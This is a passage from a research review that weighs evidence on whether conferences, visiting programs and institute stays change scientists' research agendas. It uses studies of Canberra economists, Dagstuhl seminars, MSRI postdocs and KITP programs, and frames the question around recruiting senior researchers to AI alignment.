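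One explanation is that a productive partnership gives both people a reason to keep doing what they do well together. Another is that scientists who had already settled on a specialty were more likely to find an experienced partner in it. The matching accounted for earlier papers, citations and co-authors, but not for anyone's plans. The work is also unfinished and was presented at an economics meeting. The matched scientists had published only about three papers each beforehand, so most were not senior.

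Under either explanation, counting co-authors is a poor way to detect a change of subject. It also doesn't show whose subject the partners adopted. If a visiting complexity theorist starts working with an alignment researcher on alignment, the narrower agenda is what the organizers hoped for. But the program would also record a new collaboration if the alignment researcher moved into complexity theory instead.

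The gain in publications faded when the scientists wrote without their mobile co-authors, although in Brazil it lasted longer for scientists who had several such co-authors. Ito and colleagues conclude that the benefits depend on the collaboration and don't pass permanently to the scientist who stayed at home.

### What people keep when they leave

In *Person and Place Effects in Scientific Discovery*, Chandra and Xu (2025) followed nearly 40,000 life scientists who changed institutions. Because the person stays the same, the change in a scientist's output after a move gives an estimate of how much the institution contributes. Chandra and Xu attribute 50 to 60% of the variation in output to institutions. The presence of star researchers explains around two thirds of that institutional effect.

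Chandra and Xu found that people who move to stronger institutes gain about as much as people who move to weaker ones lose. The benefit evidently comes from being there, which matters for visitors because they later leave. Suppose a strong institute adds two papers a year to the four a biologist would write elsewhere. The biologist would write six a year while there, then return to about four after leaving.

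If scientists who spend years at an excellent institution lose its advantages when they leave, a visitor who spends six weeks at one should not expect to become permanently more productive. But Chandra and Xu measured citation-weighted publications in leading journals, and it isn't obvious that an institution's influence on which problems scientists choose also ends when they leave.

A visit's effect on which problems a scientist works on may well last longer than its effect on output. High output depends on a steady supply of good colleagues, students, equipment and conversation, which ends when the scientist leaves. But a visitor who learns that a question is open, important and suited to their skills can take that knowledge home. It is almost all a mathematician needs to continue, though an experimentalist needs much more.

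However, a visitor may remember the new question and still go back to the old ones, like the complexity theorist whose contacts lapsed. Visitors are in a worse position to stay with a new question than the scientists Chandra and Xu studied, who moved somewhere new.

So scientists who return home probably keep their new problems more than their gains in productivity, but mainly if they are theorists or keep a collaborator. One could test this by checking whether the same movers take up a department's topics when they arrive and drop them when they leave, which would mean that problem choice follows the same pattern as output. If they keep working on the topics after leaving, a short stay has a better chance of lasting influence.

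### Little evidence on topic or on senior researchers

Most of these studies used outcomes that are easy to count, and few of those outcomes reveal what anyone was working on.

| Study | Contact | Main outcome | Evidence on topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and colleagues | 90 minutes | Joint grant applications | None |
| Lane and colleagues | The same 90 minutes | Joint papers, citations, keywords | Keywords over six years |
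| Campos and colleagues | Four days | Joint papers | Only whether partners shared a theme |
| Chai and Freeman | One week | Joint papers | Keywords, among attendees only |
| Kolympiris and colleagues | A colleague's absence of up to two years | NSF funding | Interviews only |
| Baruffaldi and colleagues | A funded stay abroad | Location, co-authors, publications | None |
| Ito and colleagues | Co-authorship | Publications, new topics | Share of papers on new topics |
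| Chandra and Xu | A change of institution | Publications weighted by citations | None |

These studies also provide little evidence about senior researchers. Faculty made up 73% of the Harvard participants, but full professors were underrepresented relative to their numbers at the medical school, and the main results don't separate them from assistant professors. The median political scientist on the conference programs had published nothing in the previous five years in the journals that Campos and colleagues searched. NSF's rotators were senior, at about 21 years past the doctorate when they left, but the study tracked their colleagues' grants rather than the rotators' own research. Chai and Freeman compared career stages and found that older scientists were more likely to attend but less likely to find new collaborators there.

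None of these studies covers senior scientists whose attendance depended on chance alone, as it did for the mathematicians invited to the imagined epidemics program when the pipe burst.

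## Studies comparing visitors with similar researchers who did not visit

When no chance event, such as a burst pipe, determines who visits, the next best method is to compare visitors with similar researchers who stayed at home. Evaluators have done this for economists who visited Australia, astrophysicists whom a Canadian institute brought together over four decades, and computer scientists invited to spend a week at a German conference center. An evaluation of mathematical biologists in Tennessee has no such comparison group and instead compares participants with their own earlier records. Only the Australian study includes a direct test of whether visitors took up the host's subject.

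### Economists in Canberra

Hamermesh (2005), in *The Value of Peripatetic Economists*, evaluated a visitors' program that had once hosted him. Bob Gregory, an economist at the Australian National University (ANU), had been inviting foreign colleagues to Canberra for years, and Hamermesh wanted to know whether the visits led to research about Australia. He compares Gregory to Tom Sawyer, who gets other boys to whitewash a fence for him by pretending to enjoy it.

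The economists came individually and for their own reasons, so this was not strictly a thematic visiting program. But one can treat Australia as the theme and ask the usual question of whether people who had not studied it before their visit did so afterwards.

Hamermesh studied everyone who spent at least two weeks at ANU's economics program between 1987 and 2003, counting only first visits. He left out New Zealanders, people born or educated in Australia, and one member of each pair of partners who already wrote together. That left 78 economists from 13 countries, 34 of them from the United States. Their experience ranged from a just-finished doctorate to more than 30 years in the profession. Seven were, or later became, fellows of the Econometric Society. He doesn't report results separately for senior and junior visitors.

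He emailed each of them to ask whether they had worked on an Australian topic or used Australian data before the visit, and whether they had since. He also asked for a list of papers, and excluded those in which Australia was just one of many countries in an international data set. Of the 78 visitors, 71 replied.

For a comparison group, Hamermesh asked the visitors to name a contemporary with a similar research area and publication record who, as far as the visitor knew, had never spent time in Australia. The idea was that economists know things about their colleagues that an outsider can't learn from a list of publications. Forty-seven visitors named someone, and 37 of those people answered. Hamermesh chose the other 34 himself and replaced anyone who turned out to have spent time in Australia professionally.

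Of the 71 visitors who replied, 2 had written about Australia before their visit and 33 had done so since. Of the 71 non-visitors, 2 had written about it at any time.

(33 − 2) / 71 = 0.437

0.437 − 2/71 = 0.408

For every 100 visitors, about 41 apparently wrote something about Australia that they would not otherwise have written. The standard error is 0.065, giving a 95% confidence interval from about 0.28 to 0.54. Even if none of the seven people who didn't reply ever wrote about Australia, the estimate falls only to 0.372.

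Hamermesh calls this a "sesqui-difference," meaning one and a half differences. He couldn't use full difference-in-differences because non-visitors have no before and after to compare. Instead, he subtracted everything they had written about Australia over their careers. This makes the estimate slightly too low if some of that work came early.

### Would they have studied Australia anyway?

The visitors gave different reasons for coming. One wanted to see Gregory and some kangaroos and to learn about Australian labor issues. Another had a sabbatical and a young family, and a third said the winters at home were part of the reason. Some already had research on Australia in mind. One used Canberra as a base for interviews, and another wanted to start work on Australian data.

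The last two are a clear case of selection if they would have written their papers without the visit. In the abstract of the journal version, Hamermesh (2006) describes the visits as redirecting research toward Australia. He is more careful in the working paper, where he concedes that he can't say the visits caused anyone to decide to study Australia, but is fairly sure that the visitors could not have studied it without visiting.

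That second claim seems too strong. One of the two non-visitors who had written about Australia was born there but had never spent time there professionally, and had recently finished a paper using Australian data. If 15 of the 31 additional visitors would also have written about Australia without visiting, the effect would be 16 in 71, or 0.225. The 15 is a guess, and the replies that Hamermesh quotes don't contain enough information for a better one.

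How much this matters depends on the program's purpose. Some mathematicians may already be curious about AI alignment and lack only colleagues and a good problem. Helping them start is a real effect, and Hamermesh's estimate includes such effects. Organizers who hope to interest people with no prior curiosity about the subject can't expect a rate of 41 in 100.

The comparison group was also especially unlikely to write about Australia. An economist who becomes interested in Australian wages will probably go there at some point, perhaps to another university, and Hamermesh's rules exclude that person from the group. The non-visitors' rate of 2 in 71 is therefore probably too low an estimate of the share of visitors who would have written about Australia without ANU's invitation. The visitors may have added to this bias, since they knew what the survey was about when they named their matches.

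Still, only a very badly chosen comparison group could explain the whole result. If 14 of the non-visitors had written about Australia instead of 2, the effect would still be 0.24. It would disappear only if 31 of them (44%) had. It is hard to believe that so many similar economists around the world would have written about Australia without a visit, so the visits very probably led to some new work on the subject.

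The subject was not difficult to take up, though, because an economist who studies wages in Canada can study wages in Australia with the same methods and often the same questions. The visitor needs to learn about the data and the institutions, and Canberra is a good place to do that. In the switching rule, this means the learning cost was already low and the visit lowered it further. A complexity theorist who takes up alignment has much more to learn, so 0.408 is more likely to be an upper limit than a typical value for programs that invite people from distant fields.

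### Seventy-three publications and one change of career

A single publication about Australia counts as output on the theme. The 33 economists listed 73 publications, including working papers and book chapters, or about two each. By 2005, 42 of these had no citations by other researchers. The other 31 had 136 in total, half of them to four publications. Gregory's own work had 625 citations. Many of the publications were recent, and low citation counts are normal in economics, but nothing here suggests that Australia had become the main subject of many of these economists' work.

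Hamermesh estimated the monetary value of the citations from the relationship between economists' citations and their salaries. He projected how many citations the publications would eventually collect, subtracted the share belonging to Australian co-authors, and valued the rest at between $227,000 and $823,000, or about $2,900 to $10,600 for each of the 78 visitors. He calls the exercise quite speculative.

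The survey also found one visitor who did change research agenda. This economist, whom Hamermesh describes as senior, came in 1989 while working on time series and tests of statistical distributions. Another visitor pointed out that some of the work on distributions had applications in a different area. The economist wrote that the result was "a complete refocus and change of research area for me."

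In this case the suggestion came from another guest rather than the hosts, so it depended on who else happened to be in Canberra. Hamermesh quotes the economist's reply among others that came mostly from people who had *not* gone on to write about Australia. If this economist was one of them, the largest change in the study was counted as a zero in the 0.408 figure. A thematic program could likewise change a visitor's career without gaining a researcher for its theme.

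Hamermesh quotes no other complete change of area, but this doesn't show how often such changes happened, because the questionnaire didn't ask about them. It asked what visitors had got out of the stay professionally, and most of the answers he quotes describe smaller or different gains. A very senior econometrician had written many papers with an Australian statistician first met on the visit, and was still working with them. A junior economist finished three papers. Another visitor found that a "very short visit" did little for their own work, but had introduced two other people who went on to do a lot of research together.

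### Mathematical biologists in Tennessee

The National Institute for Mathematical and Biological Synthesis (NIMBioS), at the University of Tennessee, instead set up working groups of typically 10 to 12 people from several disciplines, who met two to four times over two years for three to five days at a time. Bishop (2013), in *Impacts of an Interdisciplinary Research Center on Participant Publication and Collaboration Activities*, studied 46 faculty members from the first six groups to finish their work, all of which began in 2009. Thirty-two of the 46 already had tenure, so this is one of the few studies in which most participants were senior or nearly so.

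Bishop, who worked at the institute, compared the participants' publications in 2007 and 2008 with those in 2010 and 2011. The model controlled for gender, tenure, year of doctorate, previous output and whether the person was a social scientist. Joining a group was associated with 40% more co-authors and 45% more co-authors at other institutions. It had no detectable association with the number of papers (p = 0.963) or the number of fields in which a participant published (p = 0.736).

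The fields participants publish in can change even if the number of fields stays the same. Ecology fell from 45% of participants' articles to 39%, and evolutionary biology from 16% to 10%, while mathematical and computational biology rose from 5% to 9%. Bishop (2012) was presumably describing these changes in the dissertation behind the study, which reports a shift toward mathematical fields and a "moderate effect" on publishing in new fields. *Impacts of an interdisciplinary research center on participant publication and collaboration patterns* (Bishop, Huck and colleagues, 2014) repeats the finding about new fields.

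A shift of four percentage points in fewer than 300 articles is about a dozen papers. Applied mathematics rose from 5% to 7%, but plain mathematics fell from 4% to 3%. Without a comparison group, one can't tell whether other ecologists were also becoming more mathematical in the same years. A comparison group is the first improvement Bishop lists for future research.

The timing is a bigger problem. Four of the six groups held their last meeting in 2011, and the other two met until late 2010, so the "after" period covers years in which the groups were still meeting or had only just stopped. A single paper by a whole working group could also give each member ten or more new co-authors, so a 40% increase doesn't require much new collaboration. Participants' research topics in 2013 would be better evidence of whether their agendas changed.

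NIMBioS credits its working groups with more than 300 journal papers. However, the 46 participants in six of these groups published about as much after joining as they had before. At least in these six groups, papers written with the group seem to have replaced papers that the members would have written elsewhere. That would be fine for a program meant to draw people toward a new subject, since a change in research agenda looks like this in its first year or two.

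Bishop also interviewed six of the participants whose publishing had changed most. They described collaborating with people from other disciplines whom they would not have met otherwise, and publishing in journals that were new to them. They credited organized leaders, a welcoming atmosphere and splitting into smaller groups. In the least successful case, the leaders were disorganized and tasks went unfinished. The interviews help explain how a group succeeds, but they don't measure how often groups do.

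### Astrophysicists over four decades

Contact can also last much longer. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) pays for selected researchers to meet regularly but leaves most research costs to others. Its programs each have about 20 to 40 fellows and advisers and run for five-year terms, according to CIFAR's *Research Programs*. Research Money's *CIFAR adds four new programs to portfolio of international research teams* reports that they meet twice a year and that the institute covers travel and pays a stipend. A fellow who attends every meeting would go to ten in a term.

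*Assessing the impacts of convening experts* (Buehler, Daley and Demes, 2024) examined one of the institute's oldest programs, on cosmology and gravity, which began in the mid-1980s. Its founders wanted to combine physical cosmology, particle physics and gravitational theory, which were then separate fields. The program had 93 members up to May 2022. Buehler and colleagues matched each member with one of about 26,000 co-authors, choosing someone with a similar number of papers, first year of publication and number of collaborators.

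The members' network of joint papers became much denser than that of the matched researchers, and did so faster. The members' publications from 1996 to 2021 averaged 96 citations each, while those of the matched researchers averaged 64.

Most of the difference in density would have appeared without any program. The members shared interests, and some were already writing papers together before 1987. The 93 matched researchers were drawn individually from a worldwide pool. Buehler and colleagues acknowledge that there was no reason to expect these researchers to collaborate, and treat them as a baseline for the field. They also kept several thousand papers with more than 1,000 authors in their data, and two people can be coauthors of such a paper without ever having spoken.

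The difference in citations is hard to interpret too. CIFAR chose people it considered outstanding, and the matching accounted for how much they published but not how often they were cited before they joined. The matching also used publication totals for whole careers, including the years after joining. If the program had led members to publish more, the matching would have hidden this by pairing them with more prolific people. In the early years, some members also moved to Canadian universities from places like Princeton and Cambridge, which is a much larger change than attending a meeting twice a year.

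Buehler and Daley had worked at CIFAR, although both had left by the time of writing and the institute did not fund the study.

For this report, the main gap is that nobody measured which topics the scientists published on. The program brought together three fields, and the researchers had complete publication lists covering four decades. They could have checked whether particle physicists who joined began to publish on cosmology, and whether they did so sooner or more often than those who didn't. Few other programs have records long enough to show a lasting change in what scientists study.

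### Invited to Dagstuhl, but absent

Schloss Dagstuhl, a conference center in rural Germany, hosts week-long seminars in computer science. In the 2000s, organizers invited an average of 52 people to each seminar, and 38 came. In *Static and Dynamic Aspects of Scientific Collaboration Networks*, Staudt, Schumm and colleagues (2013) compared invitees who attended with those who did not.

Researchers who were invited but declined are a better comparison group than any of the others. The organizers judged both them and the visitors suitable for the theme, so the comparison holds fit roughly constant, which matching visitors with researchers from a database can't do. It doesn't hold enthusiasm constant, since people who decline may care less about the topic, although they may simply be busy.

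Staudt and colleagues used DBLP, a database that covers almost all of computer science, to follow both groups year by year. They counted people's papers and co-authors. Within each group, they measured what share of the joint papers involved two or more of its members, and what fraction of all possible pairs had written together. They expected attendees to collaborate more with each other after a seminar, and had themselves found Dagstuhl a valuable place to meet people.

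Seminar attendees and absentees published about the same amount. Both groups became more active in the years before a seminar and slightly less active a few years afterwards, probably because organizers tend to invite people at the peak of their activity. Researchers using a simple before-and-after comparison that started early enough could have attributed that rise to the seminar.

Attendees wrote more of their papers with each other than those who did not attend, both before and after the visit. People seem to accept an invitation partly because they already work with others who are going. This makes it harder for a program to attract outsiders. If organizers invite 30 alignment researchers and 20 complexity theorists, the theorists are more likely to decline.

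Dagstuhl also tries to start new areas by bringing together people from separate fields. Staudt and colleagues picked ten seminars whose invitees didn't overlap strongly with the participants of any one conference. As expected, these people had collaborated less beforehand, but their collaboration did not visibly increase afterwards. It also made no difference whether researchers had been publishing for up to 5 years, up to 15 years, or longer. The last group is the closest in the study to the senior researchers whom alignment programs want.

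Staudt and colleagues judged the results from plots and did not estimate an effect with a margin of error, so a small effect would not show up. In the Harvard experiment, sharing a room raised a pair's chance of applying for a grant together by 0.12 percentage points. The 38 people at a typical seminar form 703 pairs, so an equal rise in co-authorship would add less than one new pair per seminar. The data also end in 2009, only about a year after the latest seminars. The measures cover only who wrote with whom, so they would miss a computer scientist who went home and started working alone on a new problem.

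The study makes it unlikely that a week together regularly transforms how a group collaborates. It is also a reason to be cautious about satisfaction surveys, since the researchers had enjoyed the seminars and found them useful.

### Does longer contact do more?

| Program | Contact | Compared with | Main result | Evidence on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANU (Hamermesh) | Two weeks or more, in one stay | 71 similar economists who had not worked in Australia | 0.408 additional visitors writing on Australia, per visitor | Any work on Australia |
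| NIMBioS (Bishop) | Usually 6 to 20 days, over two years | The same people earlier | 40% more co-authors, no more papers | Journal subject categories |
| CIFAR (Buehler and colleagues) | Regular meetings, for years | 93 matched co-authors | Denser network, more citations | None |
| Dagstuhl (Staudt and colleagues) | One week | Invitees who stayed away | No visible change | None |

Read from the bottom up, the table seems to show that a week of contact has no effect but longer contact does. This fits the idea that people from different fields need time to find a shared problem. The experience of the visitor to Canberra who got little out of a very short stay probably fits it too.

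But the studies differ in the quality of their comparison groups as well as in the length of contact. The week-long seminars have the best comparison group and the smallest result. The CIFAR program has the longest contact, but its comparison group would look less connected even if the program had no effect, and the Tennessee study has no comparison group. Dagstuhl's attendees also had a denser network than the absentees, but it was already denser before they came, and some of the CIFAR members' lead may also have existed before they joined. The outcomes differ too, since a visitor can write one paper on Australia alone, while a network becomes denser only if many people change what they do.

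A better test would compare long and short stays within one program. Hamermesh's visitors stayed from two weeks to a year, but he doesn't report whether those who stayed longer were more likely to write about Australia. That comparison would also need care, because people who already plan to study a country have a good reason to book a longer stay.

Some evidence suggests that visits help established researchers in other ways. Among 370 bioscience professors in Japan, international research visits brought promotion about a year sooner, according to *International research visits and careers* (2015). Visits by tenured staff led to earlier promotion to a chair, while postdoctoral fellowships had no lasting effect on promotion. But these professors may have been promoted for doing more of the same work rather than for taking up new problems.

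### What an additional researcher might cost

Hamermesh did not know what ANU spent on its visitors. Suppose that a program costs $15,000 per visitor. This figure is invented, though it is of the same order as the estimate for the Simons Institute. If the program has the same effect as the visits to Canberra, each additional researcher who writes on the theme costs

$15,000 / 0.408 ≈ $36,800

If one in ten of these researchers stayed with the theme for years, the cost of each agenda change would be ten times as high, or about $368,000. A program with 40 visitors would cost $600,000 and produce about 16 additional researchers who write on the theme, of whom one or two would stay.

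The result depends heavily on the effect that one assumes:

| Assumed effect | Cost per additional researcher who writes on the theme | Cost per researcher who stays, if one in ten does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.54 (top of the confidence interval) | $28,000 | $280,000 |
| 0.408 (Hamermesh's estimate) | $36,800 | $368,000 |
| 0.28 (bottom of the confidence interval) | $53,000 | $530,000 |
| 0.225 (15 of the 31 would have written anyway) | $67,000 | $670,000 |
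| 0.05 (invented, for a theme far from visitors' own work) | $300,000 | $3 million |

The one-in-ten figure is also invented, and no study described here provides a better one. At $15,000 each, the 71 respondents' visits cost about $1.07 million. If the senior economist who met the right fellow guest in 1989 was the only respondent to change research area because of a visit, the visits led to one such change, which may have had nothing to do with Australia.

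## What participants and institutes report

Asking visitors about their careers can reveal things that publication records don't show. Hamermesh, for example, learned only from a survey reply that one economist had completely changed research area. Institutes do survey their visitors, but the most thorough surveys have gone to young ones. Senior visitors' accounts appear mainly in the histories that institutes publish of their best programs.

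### Former postdocs in Berkeley

The Mathematical Sciences Research Institute (MSRI) in Berkeley, now SLMath, runs programs of one or two semesters that include postdoctoral fellows, each with a mentor. In 2023 it hired an outside evaluator to survey the people who had held these fellowships since 2016. McClain reports in *Evaluating MSRI's Postdoctoral Fellowship Program 2016-2023* that 154 of the 220 former fellows (70%) replied. It took four reminders and a search for the new addresses of fellows who had changed jobs to get this response.

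The most relevant question was: "To what extent did your experience at MSRI help you develop new research directions?" Respondents could choose "not at all," "somewhat," "significantly" or "a great deal," and 106 of them (68.8%) chose one of the last two. Even if the fellowship did nothing for the 66 fellows who didn't reply, those 106 would be 48% of all fellows.

This is a good result for MSRI but weak evidence that its programs change research agendas. The fellows had finished their doctorates two years earlier on average, and a fifth had come straight from graduate school. People at that stage are expected to find new directions, and many would have found some in any good department. A "new direction" can also be a new question in the same area of mathematics. In three of the four possible answers, the respondent gives the institute some credit.

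McClain also asked respondents whether they still worked in the research area they had pursued at MSRI. Those who had changed areas but still did research could say how many years after the fellowship they had switched. These questions come very close to asking about agenda change, but McClain does not report the answers in the findings.

Those answers would be worth publishing because the same people also described their contact with their mentors. Just over a quarter still had a research collaboration with their mentor, and 18% were never in touch. If continuing collaborations keep people on a new problem, as the switching rule predicts, those still collaborating should have stayed in their MSRI research area more often. MSRI could check this with the responses it already has.

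The survey was also meant to gather support for MSRI. One of its last questions asked for anything that might help "make our case to the NSF," and the 46 replies were overwhelmingly positive. One former fellow called the stay a life-changing experience "which defined all directions of my research ever since." The summary is also more favorable than the data. According to the summary, the fellowship was "crucial" in getting a new or better position for 87% of respondents, but that figure includes everyone who answered "somewhat." Only 53.9% chose "significantly" or "a great deal."

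### A year without meetings

The pandemic created something close to a natural experiment within the MSRI survey. The institute moved everything online in the spring of 2020, and the next year's fellows were partly online and partly in Berkeley. McClain lists the results by year without drawing this comparison:

| Year of fellowship | Replies | New co-authors per person | Papers from work at MSRI per person |
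|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–19 | 19 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 2019–20 | 22 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 2020–21 | 16 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| 2021–22 | 19 | 3.1 | 2.1 |

There were 38 respondents from the two disrupted years and 38 from the two years on either side. Those from the disrupted years gained 44 new co-authors through the fellowship, and the others gained 92, but the number of papers was almost the same, 79 and 83. The conference studies found the same pattern.

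The groups are small, the numbers are the fellows' own estimates, and some of the 2019–20 fellows had normal stays before the virus arrived. The pandemic also made it harder to start a collaboration anywhere. Still, the drop fits what fellows wrote about that time, when several said they found it hard to talk to anyone they didn't already know. McClain reports new research directions only for all years together, so it isn't clear whether the online fellows also reported fewer of them.

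### Seven replies from Los Angeles

MSRI has surveyed three generations of postdocs, going back to 2004. These surveys did not cover the senior mathematicians who attended the same programs.

IPAM surveys the alumni of a long program after the second reunion, two and a half years later. IPAM's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) describes one such survey, for a program on quantum mechanics, mathematics and statistics, which drew seven replies. A majority of the respondents, possibly as few as four people, ticked boxes indicating that the program had helped their research, collaborations and careers.

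An exit survey for a program on computing for materials science did slightly better, with 16 replies, seven of them from people who had held a doctorate for more than five years. Over three quarters of respondents highly rated the chance to collaborate outside their discipline. But they were rating the opportunity before anyone could know what would come of it.

Reunion turnout suggests that institutes lose touch with many participants. IPAM's four reunions that year drew 97 people, or about 24 each, while its two long programs had 128 participants, or 64 each. The reunions were for different programs, so the comparison is rough, but well over half of participants seem to miss any given reunion.

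In an award abstract for IPAM, the National Science Foundation describes programs that "launch both junior and senior scientists on new research directions." Seven replies are too few to support the claim about senior scientists. IPAM also analyzes the publications from its completed programs, which is a better way to test the claim, provided that someone compares each participant's work before and after the program.

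The free comments give more detail about how a change might begin, or fail to. During IPAM's program on the mathematics of intelligence in the fall of 2024, one participant spent a workshop week learning to program in Python with ChatGPT's help, and by the end had written a video game based on geometry and Galois theory. The participant wanted to be able to talk to the people there who worked on deep learning, and was doing part of the work of switching fields to make that possible.

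Other comments on the same program were less positive. One person wrote, "Seniors only talk with seniors," and another said that senior participants spoke only to people they already knew. Two anonymous complaints are weak evidence, but they describe a real risk for any program that relies on new acquaintances to change what senior scientists work on.

The director of the Isaac Newton Institute (INI) makes the largest claim, writing in its *Annual Report 2016-17* that the institute "routinely changes the lives of its visitors." A senior participant in a program on linking and anonymizing data was more specific, saying the ideas would "keep my group busy for one or two years." But if the group then returned to its old work, it would have produced research on the program's theme without changing its agenda. INI has many senior visitors it could ask whether their agendas changed. In that program,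 28% of participants were 50 or older, as were 44% in a parallel program on forensic statistics.

Organizers' reports tend to list work in progress. The Isaac Newton Institute's *Geometric and Categorical Lie Theory* covers a four-week program with 50 visitors and names 11 groups of collaborators. Most groups were continuing or finishing joint work, including a book and a three-year project. One trio began working together after a lecture. A program should produce such work if it is meant to deepen a field, but the organizers don't say that anyone changed subject.

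### A string theory paper and a collider program

The histories contain more dramatic changes. KITP's favorite example is its 2004 program "Collider Physics," and it concerns scattering amplitudes.

Quantum theory predicts only how likely each outcome of a particle collision is. Physicists calculate that likelihood from a number called a scattering amplitude. They need amplitudes for ordinary collisions so that they can recognize unusual ones. The standard method is to draw every way the particles could interact, calculate a term for each drawing and add the terms up. The number of drawings grows quickly. When two gluons (the particles that bind quarks together) collide and produce two more, the simplest version of the calculation needs 4 drawings. If they produce four, it needs 220. Yet the total sometimes simplifies to a single line, which suggested to physicists that there must be a better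 way to calculate it.

KITP had planned the program to improve predictions for two particle colliders, Fermilab's Tevatron and CERN's Large Hadron Collider. In December 2003, a month before the program began, Edward Witten of the Institute for Advanced Study published a paper that applied string theory to scattering amplitudes. String theory treats particles as tiny vibrating strings, and most string theorists had little to do with collider experiments. Witten connected string theory to scattering amplitudes through twistor space, a mathematical space in which points correspond roughly to rays of light.

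According to KITP's spring 2022 newsletter, the organizers then shifted much of the program toward Witten's ideas and invited him at the last minute. He came for a few days in January and gave a talk, and string theorists and collider physicists began to work on the problem together. Three postdocs, Radu Roiban, Marcus Spradlin and Anastasia Volovich, made fast progress. Witten had proposed a framework and worked out some examples, and Roiban says the three showed that it "applies to essentially all scattering amplitudes." Their result was a big step, but this description is slightly too broad, since the result concerned the simplest approximation, known as tree level, and rested on checks of particular cases rather than a general proof.

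### Who moved, and what moved them

Volovich was a string theorist in the second year of a postdoc, and collider physics was outside her field. She says she "totally switched." Roiban was in the last year of his postdoc and interviewing for his next job. He helped coordinate a KITP program on scattering amplitudes in 2017, 13 years after the first one, so his agenda did change.

But none of the three was a visitor, and none was senior. Volovich and Spradlin were postdocs at KITP, and Roiban was a postdoc in the university's physics department, so all three already lived in Santa Barbara. Volovich says she could switch partly because, at that stage of her career, she no longer had a supervisor's problems to work on and did not yet have teaching or committees. Lance Dixon, a physicist at the SLAC laboratory who took part, found it most amazing that "a large number of new, young people" moved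 into the area. He doesn't mention established string theorists doing the same, though some may have.

It is also hard to separate the program's effect from that of Witten's paper. Volovich says that if someone had told her about the program when she first arrived at KITP, she might have gone to "a couple of talks." By her account, the original program would not have led her to change fields. Witten's paper made the subject interesting to string theorists, and they could read it without attending the program.

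In terms of the switching rule, the paper offered string theorists a good open question that they could attack with tools they already had, so they had much less to learn. The program then gave them collaborators who knew the collider side. Roiban talks mainly about the speed this added, saying that things "go so much faster" when people argue in front of a blackboard. He would also bet that the field would be at least ten years behind without KITP's programs, though this is an expert's guess about all of them together and nobody can check it.

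A narrower check would compare string theory postdocs in Santa Barbara with the many who must have read Witten's paper in departments with no such program. If both groups took up scattering amplitudes equally often, the paper was enough to draw people in, and the program mostly helped them work faster.

The program succeeded largely because its organizers were willing to drop part of their plan. No committee could have anticipated Witten's paper when planning a program years ahead.

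### Physicists who took up biology

The closest parallel for senior scientists is statistical physicists moving into biology. Statistical physics explains how large numbers of simple parts, such as molecules in a gas, behave together, and its methods also suit genes, cells and populations.

KITP's *Exploring New Frontiers* (2020), a report on the institute's first 40 years, says that most of the 100 physicists in its 2001 program "Statistical Physics and Biological Information" were new to the field. That share is surprisingly high, since admission rules usually favor people who already work on the theme. It shows that a program can attract mostly newcomers when their methods fit the new problems. But KITP doesn't say how many of the newcomers were senior or how many were still working on biology five years later.

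Mehran Kardar of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) is the best example of a senior scientist taking up new problems. He was already well known for an equation that describes how rough surfaces grow. According to KITP (2018), he now also finds research questions in biology, and he partly credits the institute for this. "I have truly...lived off the ideas and collaborations that were initiated at KITP," he says. One of his visits and his work with a colleague, Leonid Mirny, led to a graduate course at MIT on statistical physics in biology. The course is better evidence of a lasting change than a single paper would be, because few professors build a course around a passing interest.

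Over several visits, Kardar seems to have added biology to his old interests rather than replaced them. In 2008 he helped organize a KITP program on a physics topic, forces that arise from random fluctuations. The program inspired his graduate student Sahand Jamal Rahi, who later switched to biophysics and was due to open a laboratory in Lausanne in 2018.

KITP describes other established scientists who did something new there, and in most cases the theme of a program had little to do with it:

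- Douglas Scalapino, one of the institute's founders, learned of a model in statistical mechanics from a scientist named Mike Creutz in the early years. He says it grew into "a great deal of what I've been doing for 40 years." Scalapino was a professor at Santa Barbara, so he had no journey home after which the idea could fade.
- Eun-Ah Kim, a physicist at Cornell, spent a sabbatical at KITP in the fall of 2016 and made a first attempt to use machine learning in the study of quantum materials. At a talk in a Microsoft laboratory on campus, Kim and a postdoc, Frank Zhang, found out where another researcher had got stuck. They finished a paper within three months. Kim credits the atmosphere and the freedom from ordinary duties, and was not there for an organized program.
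- Brad Marston of Brown University led KITP's first program on the physics of climate change in 2008. Steve Tobias of the University of Leeds, who was running a program on a different subject at the same time, dropped in on some of the talks. He noticed that Marston's methods could be useful in astrophysics, and they were still collaborating 12 years later.

Marston had turned to climate before he organized a program on it, so the program can't have caused that change. It did lead to his unplanned partnership with Tobias. KITP tries to make such partnerships more likely by putting people from different programs in the same office.

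These accounts suggest that a stay can give a senior scientist a second subject, especially if the scientist returns often or is based at the institute. They are less encouraging for organizers who want to choose that subject, because Scalapino, Kim and Tobias all found something valuable, but not in a program designed to lead them to it.

### Neural networks in Cambridge, 1997

INI's program on neural networks and machine learning, which ran from July to December 1997, is a clearer case of organizers setting out to bring fields together. In the organizers' final report (in *Neural Networks and Machine Learning*), Christopher Bishop, Haussler and colleagues explain that computer scientists, statisticians and physicists were all studying the mathematics of neural networks, but mostly in separate communities. (Bishop, then of Microsoft and the University of Edinburgh, is not the Bishop who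 studied the working groups in Tennessee.) Participants stayed for between a week and six months.

The biggest success involved researchers who work on probabilistic graphical models. These models represent uncertain quantities as points in a network and link those that depend on each other directly, such as a disease and its symptoms. Several leading researchers in this area came for long stays. In September the organizers held a one-week summer school, with 90-minute tutorials in the mornings and shorter research talks in the afternoons. Between workshops, they scheduled only two or three seminars a week, some of them introductions for non-specialists. Bishop and colleagues write that the two communities had never interacted so closely for so long.

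*From neurobiology to online gaming* (2012), an article in Plus, a mathematics magazine based at the University of Cambridge, describes the program 15 years after it took place. The program had more than 180 participants, and Bishop calls it a "deliberate act of social engineering" that gave machine learning a new paradigm. Microsoft later used the combined approach to match players in online games and to predict which advertisements people would click.

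Neural networks and conventional statistics were probably converging already. Bishop and colleagues say in their introduction that the links between them had become clear during the 1980s and 1990s. As with Witten's paper, the program brought people together when the subject was developed enough for them to make progress, and no one can tell how much later the same thing would have happened without it.

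The senior scientist in the Plus article is David Spiegelhalter, a Cambridge statistician. Long conversations with other participants gave him the insight he needed to perfect BUGS, a software package for fitting graphical models to data. The work eventually led to a 2002 paper that became one of the most cited in the mathematical sciences. "All this is due to the Isaac Newton Institute," he says. A survey a year after the visit would have missed the paper. If the program's purpose had been to recruit statisticians to neural networks, he would count as a failure, because he took ideas from neural networks back to statistics and became much better at the work he was already doing.

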